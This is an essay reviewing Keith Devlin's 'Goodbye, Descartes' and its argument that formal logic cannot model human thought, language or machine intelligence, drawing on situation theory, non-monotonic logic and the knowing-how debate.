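# Keith Devlin's "Goodbye, Descartes" and the limits of logic for modeling human minds

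## The book and the logical tradition it rejects

*Goodbye, Descartes* (John Wiley & Sons, January 1997) is a popular science book by the mathematician Keith Devlin. Devlin argues that formal logic, a system of symbols and fixed rules for deriving conclusions from premises by their form alone, explains neither how people think nor how they talk to one another. He concludes that artificial intelligence (AI) cannot produce a machine with human intelligence, at least not as a program on a digital computer. He hopes that logic's place will be taken by a "soft mathematics", which would mix mathematical reasoning with the less formal reasoning of the social sciences.

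Much of the book is history. Paul Gross, a biologist who reviewed it in Wilson Quarterly's *Mind Matters*, thought the historical analysis "superb" and the support for Devlin's main claim much less impressive. But the history matters to the claim, because Devlin wants to end a way of treating reasoning that took more than two thousand years to develop.

### A logician's doubts

Devlin was trained in the logical tradition his book rejects. He finished his doctorate at Bristol in 1971 in set theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies infinite collections and the axioms that underlie most of mathematics. In *How Will the New AI Impact Mathematics Research?*, an essay he wrote after the release of ChatGPT, he recalls that he went to Bristol to study the theory of computation, including AI, but soon switched because set theory was so much more exciting. In 1963, Paul Cohen had found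 a way to show that the accepted axioms leave certain mathematical questions open.

Early in his career he also read *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the idea that intelligence consists of following rules. Many people dismissed the book, but Devlin thought it rang true. He still tried AI in the mid-1980s, when the British company Logica took him onto a project under the Alvey Programme, the British government's response to Japan's "Fifth Generation" computer effort. He did not stay long, and by his own account he found Dreyfus's objections as pertinent as ever. He was excited, however, by newer work on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from connection strengths adjusted during training rather than from handwritten rules.

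Stanford then invited him to join a multidisciplinary research project. He moved there in the summer of 1987, initially for a year, and never moved back. His work over the next four years led to *Logic and Information* (1991), which he describes in *Curriculum Vitae* as the first complete coverage of situation theory, a mathematical framework that ties each item of information to a limited part of the world. By 1997 he was dean of science at Saint Mary's College of California and a senior researcher at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. He was hardly neutral, since he had doubted AI for about twenty-five years and had published a rival framework. This background helps explain the direction the book takes after its discussion of computers, though it doesn't count against his argument.

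The bookseller Powell's lists eleven chapters. After the opening chapter, "Patterns of Mind", three cover the history from the Greeks to the computer ("A Passion for Order", "The Laws of Thought", "From Symbols to Silicon"). Two deal with linguistics and one, "Machines that Think", with AI. In the next three, "Communication Is the Key", "Verbal Tangos" and "The Cheshire Cat's Grin", Devlin turns to context, conversation and information. Powell's lists the last chapter as "Goodbye, Descartes". The mathematician Philip Davis, whose review in SIAM News' *Beyond the Pillars of Hercules* centers on that chapter, calls it "Soft Mathematics", the name of Devlin's closing idea, but the bookseller's list is probably the better guide to the printed heading. Devlin gives his verdict on machine intelligence on page 183, with well over a hundred pages left, according to *NOTES* (2009), a reader's page-by-page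 notes on the book.

### Inference by form alone

Aristotle's logic deals with syllogisms, arguments with two premises, three terms and a conclusion. For example, all mammals breathe air and all whales are mammals, therefore all whales breathe air. Logicians abbreviate the pattern as MaP, SaM, therefore SaP. The letter "a" stands for "all … are", S and P are the subject and predicate of the conclusion, and M is the middle term, which appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. Devlin, as quoted in *NOTES*, describes such an inference as "elimination of the middle term".

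The argument is valid because of how its terms are arranged, whatever those terms are. Replacing "breathe air" with "are made of tin" gives "all mammals are made of tin, all whales are mammals, so all whales are made of tin." The conclusion is false, but only because a premise is false, and anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion. By contrast, "all whales are mammals, all dogs are mammals, so all whales are dogs" is invalid, because its arrangement of terms allows a false conclusion to follow two true premises.

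One can therefore sort good arguments from bad by looking only at the positions of the words and ignoring what they mean. This also leaves a finite number of patterns to check. Each of the three statements has one of four types (all are, none are, some are, some are not), which gives 64 combinations. The middle term can be arranged in four ways, so there are 256 patterns, and each needs checking only once.

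The Stoics, a Greek school that began with Zeno of Citium around 300 BC, did the same for whole propositions. Devlin (1996) sets out their five rules in a column adapted from the book and collected in *1996 POSTS*, an archive of his monthly columns for the Mathematical Association of America. The best known, modus ponens, permits the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", whatever p and q are about. Devlin notes in the same column that a definition of "if … then" based only on whether the parts are true or false captures only some of what people mean by implication. Most people would call "if the moon is made of cheese, then Paris is in Spain" nonsense, but it is true under the modern definition because its first half is false.

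In 1847, and at greater length in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), the English mathematician George Boole turned logic into algebra. Let x stand for the class of whales, y for mammals and z for things that breathe air. Write xy for whatever belongs to both x and y, 1 for everything there is, and 0 for nothing. Then 1 − y is everything that is not a mammal, and "all X are Y" becomes the statement that nothing is both a whale and a non-mammal:

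x(1 − y) = 0, or equivalently x = xy.

In the same way "all Y are Z" becomes y = yz. Substitute the second equation into the first:

x = xy = x(yz) = (xy)z = xz, and so x(1 − z) = 0.

The conclusion is that all whales breathe air. The y has disappeared, as Aristotle's middle term did, and one can do the algebra without thinking about whales. Devlin places this separation of symbols from their meaning "at the very heart of modern logic" (p. 77, quoted in *NOTES*).

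In a *1997 POSTS* column abridged from the book, Devlin (1997) describes the unknowns in Boole's equations as "not numbers but human thoughts". This describes Boole's ambition better than his algebra. In the equations above, x is a class of things, and the equations hold for classes whether or not anybody is thinking about them. Devlin's main target is the further claim that minds work this way.

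### Machines and grammars

A machine can carry out any step in an argument that depends only on the shapes of the symbols. W. S. Jevons demonstrated a mechanical logic machine to the Royal Society in 1870, and Alan Turing supplied the general theory in 1936. Turing imagined a device that reads one square of a paper tape at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a finite table specifies what the device writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such devices could carry out any calculation that a person could do by following a rule. He also described a single universal machine that could do the work of all the others by reading their tables off its own tape. A computer running a program is essentially a universal machine of this kind.

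In 1956 Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon of the RAND Corporation produced the Logic Theorist, a computer program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Whitehead and Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Devlin points out that this was an easy test because propositional logic has a tiny, rigid language and a handful of fixed rules. In 1976 Newell and Simon went much further with their "Physical Symbol System Hypothesis", which states that manipulating symbols is in principle enough for intelligence. The research that followed this approach is known as symbolic AI, or "good old-fashioned AI". Its programs store knowledge as explicit statements and reason over them with written rules.

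An expert system is a symbolic program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, had several hundred rules about bacterial infections. When the "if" part of a rule matches the facts about a patient, the program adds the "then" part to its conclusions. Apart from handling degrees of confidence, the program applies modus ponens repeatedly. The Alvey work that Devlin joined came under the heading "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems", so he had seen this approach first-hand.

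The linguist Noam Chomsky, from the mid-1950s, gave grammar a similar treatment. In a grammar of his kind a sentence is whatever a fixed set of rewriting rules can generate. A toy version needs five rules:

- S → NP VP (a sentence is a noun phrase and then a verb phrase)
- NP → DET N (a noun phrase is a determiner and then a noun)
- DET → a, the
- N → whale, dog
- VP → sleeps

The grammar builds a sentence by starting from S and repeatedly replacing a symbol on the left of an arrow with something on its right. It can produce "the whale sleeps" or "a dog sleeps", but never "whale the sleeps". The rules contain no information about what a whale is. Chomsky's own example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which English speakers accept as grammatical although it makes no sense. On this view, grammar is a matter of syntax (the arrangement of symbols by rule) and doesn't need semantics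 (what the symbols mean). Such a grammar can also be programmed into a computer. Devlin writes that Chomsky seemed to have made possible machines that understand and speak everyday language, just as other researchers were starting to take thinking machines seriously.

### Why Descartes

René Descartes's name in the title stands for an outlook, though Descartes (1596–1650) invented none of this machinery. Davis, in his SIAM News review, says the outlook includes reducing a whole to its parts and separating mind from matter. Paul Caro, in *Aesthetic visions beyond logic* (Times Higher Education, 1998), connects Descartes with the idea of a purely logical or mathematical science in which reasoning can be made exact.

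This outlook leads towards AI. Someone who separates mind from matter can study reasoning without studying brains, and may come to suspect that it would run just as well on other hardware. Someone used to breaking wholes into parts may divide a conversation into sentences and the sentences into words, each with its own meaning. And if reasoning is exact, it must follow rules that can be discovered.

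The label is historically loose. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes complained that syllogisms are better for explaining what one already knows than for learning anything new. The dream of calculating with thoughts belongs more to Leibniz, whom Devlin also covers. A bigger problem for the label is that Devlin agrees with Descartes on whether a machine could hold a conversation. Descartes argued in the same *Discourse* that no machine could ever arrange words so as to answer sensibly whatever people said to it. He thought so because he took reason to belong to an immaterial soul, whereas Devlin argues on different grounds.

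### Three claims in one argument

Devlin combines three claims: that logic does not describe how people think, that it does not describe how they use language, and that a computer program cannot have human intelligence. Each could be true or false regardless of the others.

In a column adapted from the book, Devlin discusses a problem typical of those that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied. A taxi hits a pedestrian at night and drives off. Of the taxis on the road, 85% are black and 15% are blue. A witness, who in tests names the right colour 80% of the time, reports that the taxi was blue. Most people put the chance that it was blue at about 80%. But out of 100 taxis, the witness would report "blue" for 12 of the 15 blue ones and 17 of the 85 black ones, so only 12 of the 29 "blue" reports, or about 41%, would be right. Devlin thinks jurors who say 80% are mistaken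 but still acting rationally, because evolution and experience have taught people to trust what someone saw over abstract figures about a population.

This is decent evidence that people do not reason with the probability calculus. Strictly, it concerns probability rather than formal logic, though Devlin treats the two together. It doesn't undermine the calculus as the standard for a correct answer, and Devlin agrees that a juror who heard the calculation clearly explained and still refused to accept it would be irrational. More generally, as Caro writes in Times Higher Education, logic captures how we think only when we think correctly, and many logicians never wanted it to do more.

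Devlin's claim about language concerns logical form, the structure that remains when one translates a sentence into the symbols of formal logic. He calls it "at best a very poor picture of mental activity". Gross quotes this passage in Wilson Quarterly and comments that most experts are less certain. One could accept Devlin's claim and still keep Chomsky's grammar, since a theory of which sentences are grammatical need not also be a theory of what people do with them.

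The claim about machines does not follow from the other two either. Devlin himself notes, in a 1996 column adapted from the book, that everyone agrees a jet flies, although it does not flap its wings or turn food into energy. A program might likewise behave intelligently by a method, logical or otherwise, that no human mind uses. To rule that out, Devlin needs a separate argument about what programs can do.

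Devlin also needs to say which programs he means. Publishers Weekly's review, *Goodbye, Descartes*, warned that AI experts would dispute his definition of their field, and the quotations show why. In Wilson Quarterly, Gross quotes the central sentence with a bracketed addition that makes the impossible goal "machine [logic-based] intelligence". The same sentence in *NOTES* lacks that restriction and refers to "a program running on a digital computer". Devlin's January 1997 column, in *1997 POSTS*, is just as broad, putting the goal out of reach of electronic computers "no matter how big or fast they get". Devlin (2001), in *2001 POSTS*, repeats the claim and refers readers to the book for the evidence. Gross's reading limits the claim to symbolic AI, but Devlin's own wording also covers neural networks, since they too run on digital computers.

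## Why Devlin says logic misses meaning and context

Devlin thinks logic fails as an account of language because it separates syntax from semantics, which is also what made it successful. Caro, in Times Higher Education, compares the symbols, as Devlin sees them, to hollow boxes. People who talk to each other need to know what the symbols mean and a good deal more.

Devlin says Chomsky left out "meaning, context, cultural knowledge, [and] the structure of conversation" (quoted in Publishers Weekly). These overlap, since much of the context of a remark is cultural. Chomsky left them out on purpose, much as a physicist might ignore friction at first. So besides noting their absence, Devlin has to show that nobody can explain communication by keeping the formal core and adding the rest afterwards.

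### "It's cold in here"

*Logic and Information*, Devlin's 1991 technical book, includes a good test case. Nancy says to John, "It's cold in here," wanting him to close the window.

A logician might write her sentence as

Cold(r, t)

where r is the room and t the time. Even this small formula depends on context, because nobody can tell which room or which time Nancy means without knowing where and when she spoke.

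Very little follows from Cold(r, t) by form alone. It follows, for instance, that something is cold at some time. Nancy's request can be written as Request(n, j, w), meaning that Nancy asks John to close the window. This does not follow from Cold(r, t), because the room could be cold without Nancy asking for anything. She might be inspecting a wine cellar and be pleased that it is cold.

John understands it anyway. He could draw on facts like these:

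- Nancy means the room they are both in, now.
- The window is open and the air outside is colder.
- Closing the window would stop the room getting colder still.
- Nancy dislikes being cold.
- John is near enough to the window to close it.
- John can feel the temperature himself, so Nancy is probably not just informing him of it.
- Hinting is an ordinary, polite way to ask for something.

People know from their culture that hints are polite. The point that John already knows the temperature is about how conversation is structured. When a remark tells a listener nothing new, the listener expects it to have some other purpose.

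Real listeners seem to weigh this many considerations. The Stanford psychologist Herbert Clark (1979) studied requests such as "Do you know the time?" A listener can reply "It's six", treating the literal question as a formality, or "Yes, I do, it's six", which answers both the question and the request. Clark proposed that listeners use at least six sources of information to decide whether the speaker meant the literal question seriously and whether they were making an indirect request.

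### Adding the missing facts

A logician could reply that the request follows by modus ponens if we add John's facts as premises, along with a rule that anyone who makes such a remark in such circumstances is asking for the window to be closed. So the example shows that the request is not in the sentence itself, but it doesn't yet show that logic can't derive it.

The harder problem appears when John learns one more thing. Suppose Nancy told him a minute ago that she is airing the room to get rid of paint fumes. Now she is grumbling, and John should leave the window alone. But in classical logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when one adds to them:

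if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ together with ψ ⊢ φ.

Here Γ is the original set of premises, φ is the conclusion, ψ is the new fact, and "⊢" means that the conclusion is derivable. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and it means that John can never take back a conclusion just because he has learned something. He can avoid the mistake only if his rule already covers paint fumes, stuck windows, Nancy rehearsing a play, and so on without any clear end.

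Non-monotonic logic gives up this property, so that new facts can withdraw a conclusion. One version is answer set programming, in which a toy rule for Nancy's remark might look like this:

request ← remark, open window, not exception

The last condition holds when the program cannot derive an exception from its facts and rules. Given the remark and the open window, the program derives that Nancy is making a request. If we add the fact "airing" and the rule "exception ← airing", the program can derive an exception, so the first rule no longer applies and the program no longer derives the request. This is still formal logic, because the program only applies fixed rules to the form of the symbols. *Reasoning Requirements for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation* (2020) takes the same approach much further, with axioms for the general patterns of reasoning behind indirect requests and a proof-of-concept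 program that runs them.

Formal pragmatics addresses a different part of the problem. Pragmatics studies how speakers convey more than their sentences literally mean, and much of it goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that listeners assume a speaker is trying to cooperate. From the late 1970s, computational linguists built this kind of idea into formal models that treat an utterance as a step in a plan. Nancy wants to be warm, John can warm her by closing the window, and her remark gives him a reason to do it. The same reasoning covers "I'm freezing" and "Were you born in a barn?", so nobody has to write a separate rule for every hint. This is a decent answer to the charge that formal theories ignore the structure of conversation.

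Such logics may even describe how people think. In *Human Reasoning and Cognitive Science* (2008), Keith Stenning and Michiel van Lambalgen argue that people apply general knowledge to language and context through processes that are fast and automatic but still logical. They model part of this with a "defeasible" logic, whose conclusions can be withdrawn, and maintain that networks of neurons could implement it. If they are right, Devlin's objection applies to classical logic, and he was too quick to extend it to logic in general.

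A cautious logician might not consider the matter settled, and the literature supports that caution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* has sections on contextual reasoning and on communication, but it still calls formalizing common sense a challenging problem. Somebody had to think of paint fumes and write the rule for the toy program, and add to the planning model the fact that people dislike the cold. John knows thousands of things about Nancy, windows and weather, of which perhaps seven matter here. Non-monotonic logic refutes the idea that formal systems cannot handle context at all, but it leaves open where the knowledge comes from and how anyone finds the relevant bit in time. Those two questions are the stronger part of Devlin's case.

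### Situations and infons

Devlin's own framework is situation theory, which Jon Barwise and John Perry began at Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Devlin and Rosenberg explain in *Information in the Study of Human Interaction* (2006) that any person, animal or machine has only partial information, so the theory deals with limited parts of reality, called situations. A situation can be a room over ten minutes, but it can also be a fictional world or a database.

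The unit of information is the infon. For the cold room it is

⟨⟨cold, room, place, time, 1⟩⟩

which is the item of information that the room, at that place and time, is cold. A 0 at the end instead of the 1 would make it the information that the room is not cold. An infon is neither true nor false by itself, only true or false of some situation. If s is the situation in Nancy's room, then

s ⊨ ⟨⟨cold, room, place, time, 1⟩⟩

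means that s "supports" the infon, or in other words that the infon is true of s. A football match in another city supports neither this infon nor its opposite, because it has nothing to do with Nancy's room. Classical logic has no such gap. Every statement is either true or false under a given interpretation.

Two situations matter when Nancy speaks. In the utterance situation, u, Nancy says certain words to John. The described situation, s, is the part of the world her words are about. If she were lying, u could be the same, but s would not support the infon. *Logic and Information* adds other situations, including an "embedding" situation, which covers anything else in the surroundings that bears directly on the conversation and so would include the open window.

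What connects u to s is a constraint, a link between types of situation. Smoke means fire, so situations of the smoky type involve situations of the fiery type, and someone who knows this can see smoke and infer a fire without seeing any flames. Devlin and Rosenberg treat language in the same way, except that people create the regularities. A shout of "Fire!" also means fire. For Nancy's words one could write

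U ⇒ C (read "U involves C")

where U is the type of situation in which someone says "It's cold in here" at place l and time t, and C is the type of situation that supports ⟨⟨cold, room, l, t, 1⟩⟩. The letters l and t are blanks. When John hears Nancy he fills them in with the actual place and time, and because the same letters occur on both sides, the place of speaking carries over into the situation she describes. That is how "here" comes to mean this room.

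So far John has learned only that the room is cold. To recognize the request, he needs a second constraint that links situations where someone remarks on the cold to a person near an open window with situations where the speaker wants that person to close it.

This improves on Cold(r, t). Speaker, listener and surroundings are now objects one can reason about within the theory, and situations can themselves take part in relations. The theory can also represent cultural knowledge, since Devlin and Rosenberg allow a constraint to hold for one community and not another. But it has much the same gap as the toy program. An analyst has to supply the second constraint, and the theory gives John no basis for choosing it over others. The analyst also decides what counts as an individual, a relation or a situation.

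The theory is not a better picture of John's mind, either. Devlin states in *Logic and Information* that there is no reason to suppose a theorist's account of an inference resembles how the agent makes it. That position is sensible, but a defender of classical logic can take it too. It is also hard to reconcile with Devlin's complaint, in *Goodbye, Descartes*, that logical form is a poor picture of mental activity.

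Requests also caused trouble for Devlin's 1991 account. He defined the meaning of a directive, such as an order, as the link between uttering it and the hearer forming the intention to obey. Tomoyuki Yamada, in *An Ascription-Based Theory of Illocutionary Acts*, objects that an order remains an order when the soldiers refuse it, and that their refusal counts as disobedience only because the order still stands. Likewise, Nancy has still made a request if John understands her perfectly but stays in his chair. Yamada keeps Devlin's notation and proposes constraints that link a speech act to its conventional effects, for example a promise to the hearer's right to rely on it. The notation could express the mistaken account and the corrected one equally well, so getting the account right still took a philosopher's judgment.

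### Soft mathematics

By the end of *Logic and Information*, Devlin called the theory embryonic at best and admitted that some people would not count it as mathematics. In *Goodbye, Descartes*, he presented this as a strength. In passages that Davis quotes in SIAM News, Devlin writes that the sciences of mind are reaching the limits of what traditional mathematics can offer, and that he expects soft mathematics to take them further.

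Devlin had tried out the idea in a column of April 1996, where Devlin explains that soft mathematics is neither applied mathematics nor mathematical modelling, and certainly not statistics. It is an attempt to blend mathematics with other approaches to a phenomenon. The result is no more mathematics than counterfeit money is money, although counterfeit money occasionally makes people rich, and soft mathematics can occasionally lead to the hard kind. His example is a rule from linguistics:

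XP → (SUB) X′ YP*

An X-phrase consists of an optional subject, then an "X-bar" (in the simplest case, a single word), then any number of Y-phrases. Replacing X and Y with noun, verb, preposition or adjective gives particular rules. Devlin writes that linguists use this pattern to describe language, and that there may never be any theorems to prove about it.

The column is fairly clear that soft mathematics would keep notation and the search for abstract patterns. It is an odd guide to what soft mathematics would add, because the rule comes from Chomsky's tradition and contains nothing about meaning, context, culture or conversation, which Devlin faults Chomsky in his book for ignoring. The cold room example gives a better idea. Situation theory provides the form of a constraint, and someone who has studied how people hint provides the content. The theory has a place for the social scientist's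 reasoning but doesn't supply it, which is probably why Devlin offers the theory only as a hint of where soft mathematics might lie.

Davis asks how Devlin can describe soft mathematics when it does not yet exist. The astronomers who predicted Neptune could at least tell others where to point a telescope. Devlin doesn't settle whether soft mathematics is soft because of its subject, because it uses intuition and diagrams where ordinary mathematics uses proofs, or because of the way people apply it. This matters because he admits in the column that a lot of what might pass for soft mathematics is "pure junk", and he gives no way to identify the junk.

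Davis also doubts that mixing mathematics with other material is new. People have always done it, as in astrology, John Dee's hermetic geometry and Leibniz's application of mathematics to ethics and law. Some of these mixtures led to significant hard mathematics, but the example of astrology shows that mixing is not a merit in itself.

Davis's history also weakens Devlin's argument, because it includes people who badly underestimated what mathematics could do. In the eighteenth century Denis Diderot thought mathematics had gone about as far as it could, and the Aristotelians before him had regarded a mathematical science of change as a category mistake. Devlin may still be right about conversation, but the failure of existing mathematics is weak evidence about mathematics that nobody has invented. Devlin cites the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota in support, but Rota predicted that vague concepts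 such as motivation and purpose would one day become formal parts of a "revamped logic". That prediction seems closer to the non-monotonic logicians' position than to Devlin's, and both Devlin and Davis notice that Rota isn't ready to abandon Descartes.

Caro's deeper objection, in Times Higher Education, is to the assumption that form leaves out content. He draws on Douglas Hofstadter's reading of Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel gave every formula of a formal system a number, so that statements about numbers could also be read as statements about the system's own formulas. Symbols governed only by rules could then describe the system itself, and the rules limited what one could sensibly take them to mean. Caro suggests that the mind might get meaning in a similar way, though he rightly calls the assumptions behind this tenuous. Gödel's construction shows that structure can restrict interpretation,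 but that is far from explaining the example of Nancy's window.

Devlin argues more convincingly that a science needs rigorous concepts to make tough predictions. Situation theory predicts nothing about John until someone writes the second constraint, and an analyst who already knows that John closed the window can always write one that fits. But an informal theory can sometimes predict well, and Devlin had already been working with one that does.

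### The work with Duska Rosenberg

In 1972 the sociologist Harvey Sacks discussed two sentences from a child's story: "The baby cried. The mommy picked it up." Nearly every English speaker takes the mommy to be the baby's mother and "it" to be the baby, though the words allow other readings. Sacks explained this by the social knowledge that speakers share. One can check the claim by asking people, without using mathematics.

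Devlin and the sociologist Duska Rosenberg re-analysed the story in *Language at Work* (1996), a book that came out shortly before *Goodbye, Descartes*, and returned to it in their 2006 chapter. The first sentence describes a situation s with exactly one baby, b:

s ⊨ ⟨⟨cries, b, t₀, 1⟩⟩

Here t₀ is the time of the crying. The word "baby" can classify someone by stage of life, alongside "child" and "adult", or as a member of a family. People associate the stage of life with crying. When the listener hears "the mommy", they switch to the family scheme and apply the constraint that every baby has a mother. The word "the" implies a unique mother in s, so the listener takes her to be the mother of b.

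The analysis shows exactly where the switch has to happen, which Sacks's prose does not. But Devlin and Rosenberg could put the switch in the right place because they, like everyone else, already knew how people hear the story. They say that one can state the conclusions without mentioning information. They hoped to produce a description precise enough for people who design information systems.

A large computer manufacturer used a "problem report form" to record each repair visit. When the forms were on paper, staff in different departments cleared up doubtful entries by talking to each other. The company then moved the forms into a database and later added an expert system to interpret them, and things got worse. The database stored the information only in the format its designer had specified, but the people who read the reports wanted different things from them.

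The computer scientist John Sowa, in his review of *Language at Work* (1998), reproduces a typical entry in which the customer's complaint is "TRACTOR SLIPPING" and the engineer's remedy is "RESET TRACTORS TO ORIG POSITION". The tractors are presumably the toothed wheels that feed paper through a printer, which a reader has to know already. Sowa points out that programs had handled grammar increasingly well for thirty years, and that the difficulty was the huge amount of knowledge about machines that an engineer brings to those few words. Sowa had worked on formal knowledge representation himself, and his point supports Devlin's diagnosis.

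Devlin's remedy is less impressive. He and Rosenberg compare their method to a pontoon in the middle of a river, with mathematics on one bank and sociology on the other. An analyst formalizes a little, finds the difficulty, and then "zooms in" to formalize that part in more detail. In their 2006 chapter, they report that the method led the company to reorganize how staff completed and used the forms, with better information flow and efficiency, but they give no figures. Sowa reports that they had not automated the analysis and had not yet been able to redesign the company's information systems, though the company valued the work enough to keep employing them. He also thought the book gave too little detail for a reader to learn the method. Two skilled people, one from mathematics and one from sociology, had found something useful, but it was not a new branch of mathematics.

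Devlin (1998) kept the larger hope, and an August column in *1998 POSTS* repeats the book's prediction that the rise of the human sciences will influence the kinds of mathematics people do. Infons survived in philosophy, where the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* refers readers to Devlin for a detailed account. His next big application was intelligence analysis, funded by a US government research programme. *Modeling Real Reasoning* (Devlin 2009) takes ten features of everyday reasoning from a handbook by the former intelligence analyst Richards Heuer. For example, reasoning depends on context, people often have to reason from incomplete or conflicting information, and they backtrack to examine their assumptions.

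Devlin writes that formal logic embodies none of the ten items on his list. This is roughly true of classical logic, but non-monotonic logicians had been working on incomplete information and withdrawn conclusions for decades. His last item is that reasoners often rely on tacit knowledge they may be unable to put into words. This is harder for non-monotonic logic and situation theory to handle, because nobody can write down a rule with exceptions, or a constraint, for something nobody can state.

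## Why Devlin says machines do not think

Devlin's case against machine intelligence also relies on tacit knowledge. He allows that AI may have stalled because people have not tried long or hard enough, but he suggests another explanation. In a passage that Gross quotes in Wilson Quarterly, Devlin writes that human intelligence involves knowing how, and that "knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that". Knowing how is having a skill, such as riding a bicycle, while knowing that is knowing a fact one can state, such as that bicycles have two wheels.

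Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Human intelligence involves knowing how.
2. Knowing how cannot be reduced to knowing that.
3. A program running on a digital computer has only knowing that.
4. Therefore no such program can have human intelligence.

The passage doesn't state the premise about what a program has, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about computers. Because Devlin offers the argument as an explanation of AI's slow progress, it also has to be a better explanation than the alternatives, such as a lack of effort or that researchers had mostly been writing the wrong kind of program.

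Few people would deny that human intelligence involves knowing how to do things. John used a skill when he took Nancy's hint about the window, and so does anyone who tells a joke well. The claims that skill is more than factual knowledge and that a program can have only facts are much easier to dispute.

### Ryle's regress

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle made the distinction famous. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first considering the right truths and then applying them. He imagines a clever chess player who tells a stupid one every rule and maxim he can think of. The stupid player memorizes them all but may still play badly, because he can't see which maxim fits the position or work out how to apply it. Another maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, since he could misapply that one too.

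Ryle makes the same point about logic with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll. A pupil accepts "p" and "if p then q" but can't see that q follows. His teacher adds the premise that if both are true, then q is true. The pupil accepts this too but still can't see that q follows, and the same thing happens with every further premise the teacher adds. The pupil lacks the ability to draw the inference, and accepting more premises won't give it to him.

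The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out one version of the general argument, which combines three assumptions:

- Whoever does something uses their knowledge of how to do it.
- Knowing how to do something consists in knowing some truth.
- To use one's knowledge of a truth, one must contemplate that truth.

But contemplating a truth is also something people do, so it requires its own knowing how. That knowing how would consist in knowing another truth, which one must contemplate first, and so on without end. Nobody could ever begin. But people do act, so at least one assumption is false, and Ryle rejects the assumption that knowing how consists in knowing a truth.

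One can just as well blame the other assumptions behind the regress. The philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out that people leaving a room turn the doorknob without thinking about it, even though they are using their knowledge that turning it opens the door. Not everything people do uses a skill, either. A clumsy person who trips isn't using knowledge of how to tumble, as a clown does when tumbling on purpose. If a truth can come to mind in the same unplanned way, recalling it requires no further skill and the regress stops.

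Some philosophers have since revived the regress by arguing that people can apply their knowledge well or badly even when they do so unintentionally. The stupid chess player, for example, applies his badly. In its simple form, though, the regress refutes only the idea that a person silently recites instructions before every act. A skill could still be factual knowledge of a less bookish kind.

### How experts lose their rules

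Hubert Dreyfus, whose early attack on AI had impressed Devlin, came to a similar conclusion by looking at how people learn. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart around the time of Devlin's book, describes five stages on the way from novice to expert.

A novice driver follows rules that can be applied without experience, such as changing into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, and has learned what "straining" sounds like from examples, because no description would be adequate. A competent learner has too much to attend to, and so has to choose a plan and ignore whatever doesn't bear on it. For example, a chess player who decides to attack the king stops worrying about pawns elsewhere. A proficient player sees at once that an attack is called for but still has to calculate how to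 carry it out. An expert also sees at once how to carry it out.

The Dreyfus brothers tested this on Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess. Kaplan had to add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own over a series of games. He can hardly have been reasoning through the positions, and the Dreyfuses think he was recognizing them, much as a politician recognizes faces. They cite an estimate that a master can distinguish roughly 50,000 types of position.

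If the Dreyfuses are right, anyone who builds an expert system by interviewing experts is asking for the wrong thing. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of such systems, found that experts kept rejecting the rules he attributed to them, and complained that knowledge was in danger of becoming "ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfuses reply that expertise consists of exactly those special cases. In their view, an expert asked for rules can only recall the ones he learned as a beginner, so a program built from them is at best competent. They also explain common sense as a skill for coping with everyday things, which children develop over years of activities such as playing with water.

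Feigenbaum answered that people who tie their shoes without thinking once had to think about every step, and that this knowledge is still there but has been "compiled", so that it runs without attention. Kaplan's games can't settle whether he was right, since they show at most that Kaplan wasn't consciously following rules. The question makes little difference to an engineer building an expert system, who can't use rules that the expert can't state, even if they exist.

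The Dreyfuses overreached when they said that computers fail in every area to rival the experts whose rules they use. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, partly by searching millions of positions a second. It won without Kaplan's kind of skill. Devlin's conclusion is about *human* intelligence, so Deep Blue doesn't refute it, but the match shows how little that conclusion rules out, since a machine might lack every human skill and still do the job better.

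### The reply from Stanley and Williamson

For decades most philosophers took Ryle's distinction for granted. Then Stanley and Williamson (2001) argued in "Knowing How" that knowing *how* is a kind of knowing *that*. If they are right, Devlin's argument has a false premise.

One argument that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact starts from grammar. "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper" means that Mary knows a fact that answers the question of where she can find one. "Mary knows how to swim" has the same structure, so it should mean that she knows a fact that answers the question of how she could swim. *On Amnesia and Knowing-How* (Bzdak, 2008) quotes an analysis in which Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way that she knows to be a way for her to ride one, and she thinks of that way "under a practical mode of presentation".

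The last condition is needed because of cases like this one. A swimming instructor points to a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes it, and it is true, but he would still drown. According to Stanley and Williamson's account, he has the right fact but thinks of it in the wrong way, as something he has watched rather than something to do.

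John Koethe, one of several critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, worries that the practical mode of presentation is just knowing how under another name. Others object that the grammar is peculiar to English. French speakers say "Marie sait nager", literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for knowing how to do something. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, denies that Stanley and Williamson give any reason to take their proposal seriously. The dispute continues, and Navarro (2021), in *Knowing how to*, calls the 2001 account "highly contested".

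Devlin doesn't really need to win the debate over whether knowing how to swim is a skill or a practical way of knowing a fact. Stanley and Williamson agree that the beginner at the pool is missing something that nobody can supply by telling him another fact in the ordinary way. An engineer who types sentences about swimming into a database faces the same problem either way.

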